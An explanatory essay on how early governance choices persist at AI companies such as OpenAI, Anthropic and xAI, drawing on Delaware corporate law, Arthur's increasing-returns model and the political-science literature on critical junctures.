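# Path dependence and critical junctures in corporate governance: when early choices at AI companies last

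## What it means for a company's governance to persist

Corporate governance is the rules and habits that determine who makes a company's decisions, who chooses those people, and whose interests they must serve. Founders write many of these rules while the company is small and has few owners. Path dependence means that earlier events or choices affect which outcomes are likely later, even after the causes of those events or choices are gone. A company of thousands of people may therefore run under rules that a few founders chose for reasons nobody now shares.

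The companies that build the most capable AI systems are good cases for studying how governance persists, because several of them started with rules that ordinary technology start-ups don't have. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote a public purpose into its founding documents and later gave an independent trust the power to elect directors. At Meta and xAI, the founder has control. All of these companies have since grown enormously. The question here is which early arrangements have lasted, through what mechanism and against what pressure, not whether the arrangements are good.

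### The parts of a company and who can change them

Most large American companies, including Anthropic, incorporate in Delaware, as Anthropic notes in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The law of the state where a company is incorporated governs its internal affairs, wherever its offices are. The rules below are Delaware's, and Texas, Nevada and Britain have their own.

Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, a company's board of directors manages the business or directs those who do, unless the charter provides otherwise. In practice, the board hires and dismisses the chief executive. Shareholders normally elect the directors, so whoever has most of the votes can replace the board over time.

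The charter, or certificate of incorporation, is the company's highest internal rule, and it fixes the classes of shares and their voting rights. The Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock* requires two consents to change it. The board must first adopt a resolution that proposes the change and declares it advisable, and then holders of a majority of the outstanding voting stock must approve it. Shareholders cannot start an amendment without the board, and votes that are not cast count as votes against. If a company has 100 votes and 70 are cast, a result of 50 to 20 in favour fails because the change needs 51. The same result would usually be enough for a listed company that only wants to raise the number of shares it may issue, which makes it easier to dilute shareholders' percentages than to change their rights.

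That difference explains much of the appeal of share classes. Under the Delaware Code's *Stock and Dividends* subchapter, a charter can create classes with full, limited or no voting rights and give a class special powers. SpaceX, the rocket company that now owns xAI, has Class B shares that carry ten votes each and elect a majority of the board, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The power to elect that majority is a class right, meaning a power that does not shrink when the company sells new shares. Under Delaware law, an amendment that would harm the powers of a class also needs approval from a majority of that class, even if its shares carry no vote on anything else, so someone who owns the only share of a class can block any amendment that weakens it.

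Two further provisions let founders adjust how hard a rule is to remove. A charter can require more than a majority for a particular change, say 80%, and then only an 80% vote can remove that requirement. A charter can also make a voting right depend on an outside event, so that a founder's extra votes lapse on a given date or at the founder's death without an amendment.

A nonprofit parent is a nonprofit organisation that controls a business through shares or a right to appoint its directors. A nonprofit has no owners expecting profits, and in Delaware it is commonly a nonstock corporation, which has no shareholders. A majority of its governing body can therefore change its charter, unless the charter also requires members' approval. Opposition to a change has to come from outside, chiefly from state attorneys general, who supervise charities. For example, Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in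 *As Anthropic Goes Public* that when OpenAI restructured in October 2025, a memorandum with California's attorney general established the nonprofit's authority to appoint and remove every director of the commercial company.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's charter commits it to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the "long-term benefit of humanity", according to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing.

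The balancing duty in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter is loose. Directors meet it if their decision is informed, free of conflicts of interest and not so poor that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" it. They owe no duty to the intended beneficiaries on account of the public benefit. Shareholders can sue over the balance only if they own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million of stock if that is less. Listing a company worth $500 billion would therefore cut the stake a plaintiff needs from $10 billion to $2 million, without a change to its charter.

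Case law on the duty is very new. Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues' *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (2026) reports that a Delaware judge first ruled on the duties of public benefit corporation (PBC) directors on 29 July 2026. The case involved a sale of control. Directors who sell control of an ordinary corporation must seek the best price reasonably available, a rule known as *Revlon*. The court held that this rule does not bind a PBC's board, according to Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don’t Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026).

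Leaving PBC status is easier now than it was under Delaware's original 2013 statute. That statute required a supermajority of shareholders to approve a conversion in either direction, and it gave dissenters appraisal rights, which let them have a court value their shares and collect cash. The legislature dropped both provisions in 2020, as Cooley recounts, and an ordinary charter amendment now suffices unless the company's charter requires more. So the difficulty of undoing an early choice can change after the choice is made, and people with no connection to the company can reduce it.

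### Three claims about the past

People who say history matters in a company may mean any of three things, each of which requires very different evidence.

People who say a company's governance persists may mean only that the past has some influence. When Google listed its shares in 2004, it featured its motto, "Don't Be Evil", in the prospectus. The motto had no legal force, and critics accuse the company of abandoning it, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. Someone who looked hard could probably still find traces of it in how Google's staff argue. That would show influence, but almost any company would pass such a test, so we would learn little from it.

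People who say that a company's governance persists may mean that an early choice is hard to reverse. Evidence for this claim has to identify specific obstacles, such as votes to win, a class of shareholders to compensate, or employees who would quit. Reversal can still be possible when the obstacles are large. Veeva Systems, a software developer, went public in 2013 with a conventional structure and still became a public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2021, an example that Boston 25 News also gives.

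A governance arrangement is locked in when the people able to change it would lose more than they would gain by doing so, or when no one has a way to change it. Economists have formally modeled one cause of lock-in, increasing returns, in which an option becomes more attractive the more people have used it. Lock-in is not necessarily bad, since owners may be stuck with a rule that serves them well.

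In the boldest sense, persistence means that an early choice has locked in a worse outcome. Showing this requires evidence of lock-in and a comparison with an alternative that was within reach and would be better even after switching costs. It also requires saying who would be better off, a step that arguments about founder control often skip. Whitehead, in *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods' control over the future*, objects that shares with extra votes in effect silence public investors, and reports that groups led by public pension funds are lobbying for time limits on such structures. If the funds keep losing, that is decent evidence that founder control is hard to reverse, but not that the companies are worse run. Founders can reply that their votes shield long projects from short-term market pressure, and Whitehead concedes that this argument has some merit.

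### Form and effect

An arrangement can also persist in form without persisting in effect, which means that it stays legally in place but no longer changes what the company does.

The form and the effect of a company's governance can persist separately. Suppose a charity owns one special share in a drug company, which lets it appoint three of the five directors. Twenty years later the charity still owns the share but has fallen into appointing whomever the chief executive suggests, so the form has persisted without the effect. The effect would persist without the form if the charity gave up its share but the company kept pricing medicines by the charity's old rules because its doctors and staff expected it to.

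The form of a company's governance is easy to check, since anyone with the charter can read it, but its effect is much harder to judge. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, points out that companies like OpenAI need not publish much about how they govern themselves, so outsiders rely on indirect signs. Whitehead notes that the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation keeps its legal authority over the company's directors, but that the two boards share many members, and concludes that operational power lies increasingly with the chief executive. This suspicion is reasonable, but it rests on who sits on the boards rather than on any decision they made, and directors who sit on both could still overrule management.

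The fact that a power goes unused doesn't prove much about whether it still matters, because a chief executive who expects the board to dismiss him for some act may avoid the act, leaving no record of the power's effect. The use of a power can also be misleading evidence of its strength. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and he was back four days later.

Decisions in which the old arrangement conflicted with the profitable course give better evidence of whether the arrangement has persisted. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, makes this point about the PBC form in the Boston 25 News article, saying that the real test comes when the public benefit becomes costly. An arrangement that has never conflicted with what management wanted has not faced that test, however old it is.

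### A test for persistence

Studying persistence means asking whether a company's governance would be different today if an early choice had been different, and what keeps the present arrangement in place.

A governance feature is not evidence that an early choice lasted if the company would have adopted it anyway. Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, which looks like the founder control of older technology companies. But those votes come from a single share that the company planned to issue immediately before its 2026 listing, and *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) traces elements of the design to other companies. If Anthropic had been founded differently, it could well have copied the same models before going public.

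The public purpose is more plausibly a legacy of the founding. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) looked through the company's Delaware certificates and found a stated public benefit in the earliest, from 2021: the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later certificates have the "long term benefit of humanity", and the 2026 prospectus keeps that wording with a hyphen added. The company has therefore kept a stated public purpose since 2021, with one change of phrase. The certificates cannot show whether that purpose has altered any decision.

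We also need to explain why a clause persists. It may survive because whoever holds rights under it can veto its removal, because removing it would be more trouble than it is worth, or because no one with the votes has ever wanted it gone. In the last case, survival is weak evidence that the clause will last, and the first serious attempt to remove it may succeed. Failed attempts to change a clause, and concessions made to get a change through, are therefore better evidence of persistence than long periods without a challenge.

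Nobody can found the same company twice, so answers to the first half are always estimates. The usual substitute is comparing companies that began differently and then met similar pressures. Because there are only five companies and they borrow from one another, such comparisons can make an explanation more or less likely but will rarely prove it.

### Five companies at their founding and at the end of 2026

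Three of the five need a word on what counts as their present form.

- OpenAI's business has been a PBC since October 2025 and has not listed. It submitted a confidential filing for a listing in June 2026, as Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, reported, and its president, Greg Brockman, has since said he thinks it will be ready in 2027, according to Sostav's *OpenAI будет готова к выходу на IPO в 2027 году*.
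- xAI began as a benefit corporation, Nevada's counterpart of the PBC. It merged with SpaceX on 2 February 2026, by the account in BetaNews' *SpaceX Merges With xAI in Historic $1.25 Trillion Deal* (2026), and at first remained a wholly owned subsidiary, according to Teslarati's *SpaceX’s xAI merger keeps legal liability and debt at arm’s length*. In May Musk wrote that xAI "will be dissolved as a separate company", a remark that appears in Mint's *Elon Musk is dissolving his AI company. What that means*. Whether or not the legal shell still exists, the business belongs to SpaceX, which listed in June, as Tech Times' *SpaceX IPO Opens at $135 on Nasdaq* (2026) records.
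- Google DeepMind descends from DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014 and combined with its own Google Brain team in 2023. The founding entries in the table are DeepMind's.

| Company | Founding year | Founding form | Form at the end of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 2015 | Nonprofit corporation | Unlisted PBC; the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints and removes its directors |
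| Anthropic | 2021 | Delaware PBC | Delaware PBC, listed in November 2026; the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a board majority |
| xAI | 2023 | Nevada benefit corporation | AI business of SpaceX, a listed Texas corporation under Elon Musk's voting control |
| Google DeepMind | 2010 | Private British company | AI unit of Google, within the listed company Alphabet |
| Meta | 2004 | Private for-profit company (Facebook) | Listed for-profit corporation under Mark Zuckerberg's voting control |

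## How increasing returns make an early choice hard to reverse

Economists who studied competing technologies, such as steam and petrol engines for cars, worked out how an early choice becomes hard to reverse. Their best-known explanation is increasing returns, which means that an option becomes more attractive the more it is used. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) gave the idea its standard mathematical form, which Arthur had first set out in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). The model is simple enough to work by hand. Its assumptions matter as much as its result, because several of them do not hold for a company's charter.

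### Arthur's model

Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Adopters arrive one at a time, when their old machine wears out, and each must pick A or B at once and keep it. Half of them, type R, naturally prefer A, and the other half, type S, prefer B. Nobody knows the order of arrival, so the next adopter is always equally likely to be either type.

Payoffs also rise with past adoption. Suppose a type S adopter would get *a* from technology A and *b* from technology B if nobody had used either, with *b* larger than *a*, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds *g* to its payoff. If *x* people have chosen A and *y* have chosen B, the type S adopter picks A when

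a + gx > b + gy

which rearranges to

x − y > (b − a) / g

So type S adopters abandon their natural favourite once A's lead exceeds their payoff gap in favour of B, divided by their gain per earlier adopter. Type R adopters switch to B under the mirror-image condition. Here is an example with numbers:

| Adopter | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Type R | 10, plus 2 per earlier adopter of A | 7, plus 2 per earlier adopter of B |
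| Type S | 3, plus 2 per earlier adopter of A | 10, plus 2 per earlier adopter of B |

Each earlier adopter adds 2 to an option's payoff, so type S adopters, who prefer B by 7, switch to A once it leads by 4. If nine people have chosen A and five have chosen B, the next type S adopter would get 21 from A and 20 from B, and so picks A despite preferring B. Type R adopters prefer A by only 3, so they switch to B once it leads by 2.

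Until one of those leads appears, every type R adopter picks A and every type S adopter picks B. A's lead goes up or down by one with equal probability, and sooner or later it reaches either +4 or −2. Both types then choose the leader, and each choice widens its lead, so the other technology never gets another adopter. Reaching that point takes eight adopters on average. B wins two times in three because A needs a lead twice as large.

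Someone who knew everyone's tastes but not the order of arrival could predict that one technology would take the market, but not which one. The accidents that set the order don't average out the way they would in an ordinary market. The result gets harder to change over time. At the start, a subsidy of 10 for B would decide the contest, since even type R adopters would then prefer B. Once A leads by 100, type S adopters get 193 more from A than from B, and the same subsidy no longer changes anyone's choice. The winner may be the worse technology, if the loser would have improved faster with use.

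An early choice becomes hard to reverse when its payoffs keep rising as more people adopt it. If a technology instead becomes less attractive with adoption, as when hydroelectric companies use up the best dam sites, later adopters turn to the less popular option and the two share the market. Two technologies can also share the market if their payoffs rise at first and then level off.

### Four sources, and a keyboard

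The model takes rising payoffs as given. In later work Arthur named four sources for them, which the political scientist Paul Pierson set out for his own field (Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*):

- Set-up costs. When an option is expensive to start, each further use spreads the cost more thinly, so people have a reason to pick one option and stay with it.
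- Learning. People get better at using a complicated system by using it, and their experience leads to improvements.
- Coordination. An option is worth more to each user when others use it too, as with software that has to run on other people's computers.
- Adaptive expectations. People who fear backing a loser choose what they expect others to choose, which helps to make the expectation come true.

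The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard. According to Arthur, Christopher Sholes found in 1873 that his typewriter's keys jammed when he arranged them alphabetically, and he rearranged them so that the bars for most words came up from different directions. The Remington factory made about a thousand of these machines. Employers bought them, typists learned the layout, teachers taught it, and other manufacturers copied it.

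*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) argues that the QWERTY layout outlasted the jamming problem that had produced it for economic reasons. Typists' skills had to match employers' machines, training got cheaper as one layout spread, and retraining was costly. David also made the bolder claim that the market had settled on the wrong keyboard. He cited a claim that typists who switched to August Dvorak's rival layout would recover the cost of retraining within ten days of starting work.

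That figure is hard to believe. If it were right, any large employer of typists could have retrained them all and recouped the cost within a month, without waiting for anyone else to switch. Kay (2013) also disputes the premise in *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY*, finding that QWERTY and its foreign variants, such as the French AZERTY, met their users' needs and solved technical problems efficiently. The keyboard is a fair example of a choice that lasted after the original reason for it had gone, but we shouldn't use it as evidence that markets get stuck with bad choices.

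### The objection that someone would fix it

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis think the whole literature slides between those two claims. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, separate three degrees of path dependence:

- In the first degree, an early choice lasts but does no harm. Someone who parts their hair on the left as a child may do so for life and lose nothing by it.
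- In the second degree, the choice lasts and turns out worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known that when they made it.
- In the third degree, the choice lasts, is worse, and was avoidable. Someone knew or could have found out that another option was better, and a feasible way of getting there existed, then or later.

Liebowitz and Margolis accept that the first two kinds of path dependence are everywhere, because any economy with durable machines, laws and skills has them. They deny that the third kind, avoidable mistakes, is common, because anyone who knows of a better option can profit by moving people to it.

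Liebowitz and Margolis object that adopters in Arthur's model cannot wait, and that nobody owns the technologies or sets their prices. In one of Arthur's examples, the first adopter gets a payoff of 10 from technology A and 4 from technology B, so everyone picks A, although B would have the higher payoff once more than thirty people had adopted it. Liebowitz and Margolis answer that an owner of B could pay the first adopters to take it and recover the money from later ones. A patent holder can do this for an invention, and a landowner can do it for a new business district by offering cheap early leases.

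Their best evidence is the contest between Betamax and VHS. Sony introduced Betamax in 1975 and had the American home video market almost to itself for about two years. VHS arrived in the summer of 1977 with longer recording times, was outselling Beta within months, and led by more than two to one by the middle of 1979. IIASA, the research institute where Arthur wrote his 1983 paper, presents this as a case where the technologically better format lost. But of the four magazine reviews that Liebowitz and Margolis cite, two preferred the VHS picture, one preferred Beta's and one found no difference. Betamax had a lead of about two years in a market with strong network benefits, and still lost to a rival that buyers liked better.

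Foresight doesn't always prevent lock-in. Arthur found in 1989 that adopters who correctly anticipate what later adopters will choose can make lock-in worse. If everybody expects one option to win, a far-sighted adopter has one more reason to choose it.

Pierson gives two more replies. First, a policymaker may care only about mistakes that someone could have avoided, but anyone explaining how things came to be as they are must also consider the unavoidable ones. Second, the remedy works only if somebody can own the better option. Sony's rivals could own VHS and profit from promoting it, but nobody can patent a better constitution and collect the gains.

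A company's charter lies somewhere between a video format and a constitution in how easily it can be replaced. Shareholders gain if a better charter makes the company more valuable, so a buyer who saw the opportunity could acquire the shares and change the rules, unless the charter denies votes to whoever buys them. Even then, by Liebowitz and Margolis's reasoning, a charter that costs investors a lot of money should attract offers to the people who can remove it. If the charter survives generous offers, something stronger than inertia is protecting it.

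### Why politics is more prone to lock-in

Pierson thinks increasing returns are even more common in politics than in markets, and harder to escape, partly because political action is collective. Joining a party or a campaign is worthwhile only if many others join, so people back the groups they expect others to back, and groups that have already organised have a large advantage over new ones. Pierson cites Theda Skocpol's study of American voluntary associations that at some time enrolled more than 1% of the population (half that for single-sex groups). Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above the threshold for at least five decades. The sample includes only associations that became very large, so it can't be used to estimate how long a typical one lasts.

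Politics also involves many institutions. A citizen usually cannot opt out of a law the way an unhappy employee can look for another job, so people learn skills, form organisations and make plans that suit the law as it stands. Each of these adjustments makes the law harder to change.

Authority can also reinforce itself, because people who hold it can rewrite the rules to get more of it. A small advantage may grow until opponents stop trying. Pierson treats this as a separate cause from Arthur's four because it works by imposing rules on others rather than by making an option more attractive to them.

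Finally, political results are hard to judge. Businesses can use prices and profits, but a voter who thinks a policy is failing often can't tell which part is at fault. People also tend to accept evidence that fits what they already believe. Mistakes can therefore last a long time.

The usual remedies for a poor early choice are also weaker in politics. Political institutions rarely face rivals that could take their customers, and politicians who bear the burdens of reform now may be out of office when the benefits arrive. In 1981 David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, declined to use political capital on "some other guy's problem in 2010." Designers often deliberately make institutions hard to change, to bind their successors or to make their own promises believable.

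Pierson contrasts politics with companies, whose owners are "generally in a strong position to remake their organizations as they choose". He reasons that authority in a firm is clear and that the people who hold it mostly want profit. That describes an ordinary company well but fits OpenAI and Anthropic badly. A controlling nonprofit or an independent trust divides authority on purpose, and gives some of it to people who are supposed to want something besides profit. In those respects, the two companies are more like the political institutions Pierson describes than the firms. Unlike political institutions, though, they have investors who put a price on the company and competitors who can take its business.

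### Lock-in without increasing returns

Pierson uses the term path dependence only for processes with increasing returns. The social scientist Scott Page disagrees. In *Path Dependence* (2006), he argues that increasing returns are neither necessary nor sufficient for early events to have a lasting effect, and he uses imaginary urns of coloured balls to prove it.

The standard urn model starts with one maroon ball and one brown ball. You draw a ball at random, put it back with another of the same colour, and repeat. Each draw makes its own colour more likely next time, which is a simple case of increasing returns. The proportion of each colour eventually settles, but it can settle at any value, and the early draws have most of the influence over that value.

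Page then describes an urn with four colours. Drawing red adds a maroon ball and drawing maroon adds a red one, while green and brown add each other in the same way. Each draw makes its own colour less likely next time, so there are no increasing returns. But red and maroon together behave exactly like a single colour in the original urn, so early draws still decide which pair dominates. The same can happen with rules and organisations that support one another, even if none of them becomes more attractive through its own use.

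In another of Page's urn models, both colours have increasing returns, but those for brown are so much larger that brown takes over every time. Page thinks something similar happened with early cars. Steam, electric and petrol cars all got cheaper and better as they spread, but petrol was much easier to carry to farms, and most Americans lived in the countryside. He suspects that petrol would win almost every time if we could rerun history. Arthur instead argued that petrol won because of a small, temporary lead between 1896 and 1898. We can't rerun history, so knowing that a technology improved with use isn't enough to tell whether its early lead mattered.

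Page suspects that early choices last because of exclusion. Someone who owns a QWERTY typewriter has little use for a second one with different keys. If people bought both, early sales of one would not hold back the other in the long run. Limits on money, space and time have the same effect, since choosing one thing means giving up another. A company's charter is an extreme case, because a company can only have one at a time. This closely resembles Page's "Founder Process", in which you draw one of two balls, throw the other away, and get the same colour forever.

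Founders can rarely eliminate the alternatives to an early choice. Page points out that history can affect each step of a process without affecting where it ends up. If there are a limited number of possible states, the odds of moving between them stay the same, and every state remains reachable from every other, then the starting point makes no difference in the long run. A charter that the company could always amend in any direction, at unchanging odds, would therefore eventually lose all trace of its founding, though that might take longer than the company survives. Two AI companies with very different origins could still end up with much the same structure once both have gone public, and the different routes they took would not be evidence that their founding choices had lasted.

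### The four sources and a one-off charter

Arthur describes increasing returns when thousands of adopters choose among the same few options. Some of the sources of increasing returns he identifies can still apply to a charter written for one company, even though few or no others imitate it.

Set-up costs can make a company's charter hard to reverse even without increasing returns. Founders pay lawyers, bargain with investors and sometimes satisfy regulators to set up a charter, and they would have to do much of this again to replace it. The money already spent is gone either way, so only the cost of the replacement protects the old charter. That cost doesn't rise just because the charter gets older, but it does rise if the company takes on more parties whose consent it needs.

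Learning can also make an early choice harder to reverse, though only weakly. Directors and company lawyers get better at working with unusual rules, but a rule that is used every few years gives them little practice, and few people outside the company have a reason to study it. A Delaware judge's July 2026 ruling on the duties of PBC directors gave every PBC in the state some guidance, whereas a ruling on a trust that only Anthropic has would mostly help Anthropic.

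Coordination, in Arthur's sense, requires many users, so a company gets no network benefit from being the only one with a particular clause. Where standard charter terms do carry such benefits, increasing returns favor them over a one-off charter. Suppose founders value their own design at 7 more than the standard one, and each company already using the standard terms adds 0.01 to the payoff from adopting them. Under Arthur's condition, the founders should give up their design once the standard's lead passes 700 companies. If they keep it, they must care a great deal about it, or the benefits of the standard must level off.

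Complementarity within the company can also help make an early choice hard to reverse. Investor agreements, staff contracts and board procedures develop around a charter, so changing the charter means changing them too. This is closer to the paired colours in Page's urn than to Arthur's model, because the charter is hard to change due to other arrangements rather than other users.

Adaptive expectations also work best in a large population, but a company's investors, staff and recruits are a small one. Their expectations can preserve a founding arrangement or help to end it. If they expect it to last, some will join or invest because of it, and the company will lose their goodwill if it later removes the arrangement. If they expect it to disappear when the company lists its shares, they will plan for that and may not resist.

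Pierson's mechanism of authority does not depend on other companies copying a clause. A founder with most of the votes can elect directors who will propose only the amendments the founder wants, and the holder of a class right can refuse to give it up. To tell the explanations apart, we can look at how hard a charter is to remove over time. If learning and complementarity keep it in place, it should get harder to remove with each year of use. If a veto keeps it in place, it should be about as hard to remove in its first year as in its tenth, and quick to remove once the veto holder agrees.

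## How to tell when a moment of choice is decisive

Vetoes and increasing returns explain why a choice lasts. But most of the hundreds of choices that founders, investors and directors make have no lasting effect, so we also need a way to identify the ones that mattered. Political scientists call a period when people make such choices a critical juncture.

The idea goes back to Seymour Martin Lipset and Stein Rokkan, who in 1967 traced western Europe's party systems to three "crucial junctures" in each country's history (Capoccia, *Critical Junctures*). Collier and Collier (1991) turned it into a method in *Critical Junctures and Historical Legacies*. They studied how eight Latin American countries first brought organised labour into politics. The state led this process in some countries and a party led it in others, and the Colliers traced later differences between the countries' regimes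 to that contrast. They asked separately what produced each legacy and what kept it going, and they expected every legacy to end at some point.

A rival explanation for a lasting result is a "constant cause", which produces the same result afresh each year. Suppose a founder has always held 60% of a company's votes and has always wanted a public purpose in its charter. The purpose may be there today because she still wants it. In that case the founding explains little about the purpose, though her 60% of the votes may itself be a legacy of the founding.

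*The Study of Critical Junctures* (Capoccia and Kelemen, 2007) tightened the definition of a critical juncture to a relatively short period in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect the outcome of interest. "Short" means brief compared with what follows, so a decade can count if the outcome appears a century later, but not if it appears the next year. "More likely than usual" means compared with the time before and after, so a period doesn't qualify if the same people could have made the same choice just as easily a year later.

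Capoccia and Kelemen's critical junctures differ from the accidents in Arthur's model. Arthur imagined an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers settle by chance on one side of the road. Capoccia and Kelemen reply that in Europe, politicians often decided which side people drove on. Paris introduced an official keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests spread it across much of the continent. Company charters are more like the Paris rule, because a few people with the power to choose write them.

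### Probability jump and temporal leverage

Capoccia and Kelemen measure how critical a juncture was by its probability jump and its temporal leverage. The probability jump is how much the chance of the outcome rises from its lowest point just before or during the juncture to its level afterwards. A juncture is more critical if the jump ends close to certainty. Temporal leverage is the time from the end of the juncture to the outcome, divided by the length of the juncture.

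Suppose a robotics company and its first investors spend 30 days negotiating a charter and agree to let a charity elect most of the directors. The terms last ten years, or 3,650 days, so the temporal leverage is 3,650 divided by 30, or about 120. If the chance of the charity still electing most directors after ten years was 10% at its lowest point in the talks and 80% once everyone had signed, the probability jump is 70 percentage points.

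One way to combine the measures is

score = (P₁ − P₀) × 1/(1 − ln P₁) × ln(T₁/T₀)

where P₀ is the lowest probability, P₁ the probability afterwards, T₀ the length of the juncture and T₁ the time from its end to the outcome. The charter talks score 0.7 × 0.82 × 4.8, or about 2.7. If the parties spent six months renegotiating in year eight and raised the chance from 80% to 90% with two years to go, those talks would score only about 0.13. The logarithm stops old events from winning on age alone. If the charter terms had lasted twenty years, the leverage would double but the score would rise by only about 14%.

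Capoccia and Kelemen don't want historians to publish such scores, because nobody can assign precise probabilities to past events. The formula is useful because it makes explicit the quantities people already compare when they argue about which event mattered more.

Their example of a highly critical juncture is January 1933, the month leading up to Hitler's appointment as chancellor of Germany. The historian Henry Ashby Turner found that about a dozen men made the important decisions. A return to full democracy was no longer possible, but a military regime still was, and Turner concluded from the documents that these men were free to choose. The Nazi regime lasted twelve years, about 146 times as long as the juncture, so the leverage is about 146.

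### Junctures that change nothing, and junctures for one thing only

Capoccia and Kelemen argue that a moment can be a critical juncture even if nothing changed. If people could have changed an institution, considered it and narrowly decided against it, their choice mattered as much as if they had gone ahead. Many scholars instead define a critical juncture by the change it brought about, but leaving out cases where nothing changed would bias the research. Someone who studied only the European democracies that collapsed between the wars could not tell which decisions had saved the others.

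This is why the probability jump is measured from the lowest point during the juncture. Suppose the charity's control of the robotics company has an 85% chance of lasting. Investors then demand that the charity give up control, the chance falls to 20%, the charity refuses, and the chance returns to 85%. Comparing the chance before the juncture with the chance after it would show no jump, but measuring from the lowest point shows a jump of 65 percentage points. OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023 needs to be measured the same way, since it ended with the dismissed chief executive back in his job.

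A moment of choice can be decisive for one institution but not another, so Capoccia and Kelemen insist on naming the institution first. It can be as small as a single corporation. Collier and Munck (2022), in *Introduction*, describe Timothy Scully's test of whether Chile's dictatorship of 1973 to 1990 had destroyed the strong political centre that set the country's party system apart. Scully concluded that Chile still had a viable centre, so the dictatorship was not a critical juncture for that feature, whatever else it changed in Chile. Likewise, xAI's merger with SpaceX ended its independence as a company but left Elon Musk in control of the business.

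The last step of a slow process is not a critical juncture either. If a charity's share of the votes shrinks a little with every sale of stock, the sale that takes it below half may make headlines, but the decision to make that sale matters little more than each earlier decision to sell.

### Does the choice have to be unpredictable?

Mahoney (2000) set a stricter condition in *Path dependence in historical sociology*, as quoted in *Path dependency and contingency* (2012). He requires the events that start a path-dependent process to be contingent, meaning that earlier conditions cannot explain them.

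There is a good reason to require that a decisive choice be contingent. Suppose cautious founders give their company a charitable parent, and the company then behaves cautiously for a decade. The founders' temperament may explain both the choice of parent and the company's caution, and the parent may have had no effect. Collier and Munck report that David Waldner calls this a backdoor path, in which a supposed cause and its supposed effect share a common cause. But Waldner argues that requiring contingency doesn't solve the problem, and researchers have to look for the common cause directly.

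A strict reading of the condition would also rule out most charters, since founders choose them for reasons we can often trace. Capoccia replies that contingency need not mean randomness. He takes it to mean "what happened in the context of what could have happened", borrowing from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Earlier conditions limit the options, and people make real choices within those limits.

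Mahoney has since put the condition differently. In *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis*, García-Montoya and Mahoney call an event contingent if it was unexpected given some stated set of expectations, and critical only if it was both contingent and causally important. This definition rightly excludes surprises that change nothing, such as a famous engineer's sudden resignation from a company that replaces him within a week. But it also excludes a founder's decision to keep voting control if she had always said she would, however large the decision's consequences.

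Rachel Beatty Riedl and Kenneth Roberts, in the volume that Collier and Munck introduce, instead assess the role of choice case by case. They call a juncture generative when choices shaped the outcome more than earlier conditions did, and activating when the reverse is true. This approach suits companies better because we can study a predictable decision and still ask how much depended on it.

### What earlier conditions had already settled

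Dan Slater and Erica Simmons think that researchers often start their analysis too late. In Capoccia's summary, they argue that differences between cases before a shared shock combine with people's choices during it to produce different outcomes. For example, two AI companies might both need billions of dollars in the same year. An independent trust can veto changes to the first company's charter, while the second company's board and shareholders can amend its charter freely. If only the second ends up under investors' control, the negotiators' skill may have had little to do with it.

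Capoccia accepts that researchers shouldn't assume their cases started out alike, but he replies that earlier conditions often don't lead directly to a result. People in Britain had demanded parliamentary reform since the mid-eighteenth century, yet Parliament passed the Reform Act only in 1832, after a few politicians made decisions that Thomas Ertman considers crucial. An outcome can even be one that nobody wanted. Stathis Kalyvas found that the Catholic Church and conservative politicians both opposed creating religious parties in western Europe, but that their moves against anticlerical liberals produced such parties anyway. No such party emerged in France, although the conditions there looked right.

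*What is a Critical Juncture?* (Soifer 2009) distinguishes permissive conditions, which loosen the usual constraints on choice, from productive conditions, which operate while those constraints are loose and produce the differences between cases. If a company is about to run out of cash, the shortage is a permissive condition because it makes previously fixed terms negotiable. A lender's insistence on three board seats is a productive condition. The directors could simply refuse the lender if the company had enough cash, and the shortage alone might leave the charter unchanged.

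Capoccia notes that Soifer takes no side on whether choices or structural conditions matter more, and objects more generally to accounts that list conditions without examining the decisions. The two approaches are easy to combine when studying a company. We can use the cash shortage to identify the period to examine, and we may be able to tell from the board's minutes and rejected drafts whether anyone had a real choice.

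### The hindsight objection

If a critical juncture is defined as a moment with lasting effects, a researcher can always start from something that lasted and call whatever came before it a critical juncture. The search also has no obvious stopping point, since a charter can be traced back to the founders' first meeting, and that meeting to their education.

Capoccia and Kelemen answer that researchers must also look forward from the time of the decision. They should reconstruct the options people had, including the ones rejected, and ask what would probably have followed from each. An alternative counts only if it was available at the time, and the best candidates are those the participants considered and narrowly rejected. The evidence for a rejected option can be as good as for the chosen one.

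This answer works better for options than for consequences, as their best example shows. Article 177 of the Treaty of Rome, in force from 1958, let national courts ask the European Court of Justice how to interpret European law. A low-level German customs official had suggested it, and the governments that agreed to it did not foresee its effects. It brought the court a steady flow of cases and gave national judges an ally in domestic disputes, which helped turn a set of treaties into something like a constitution.

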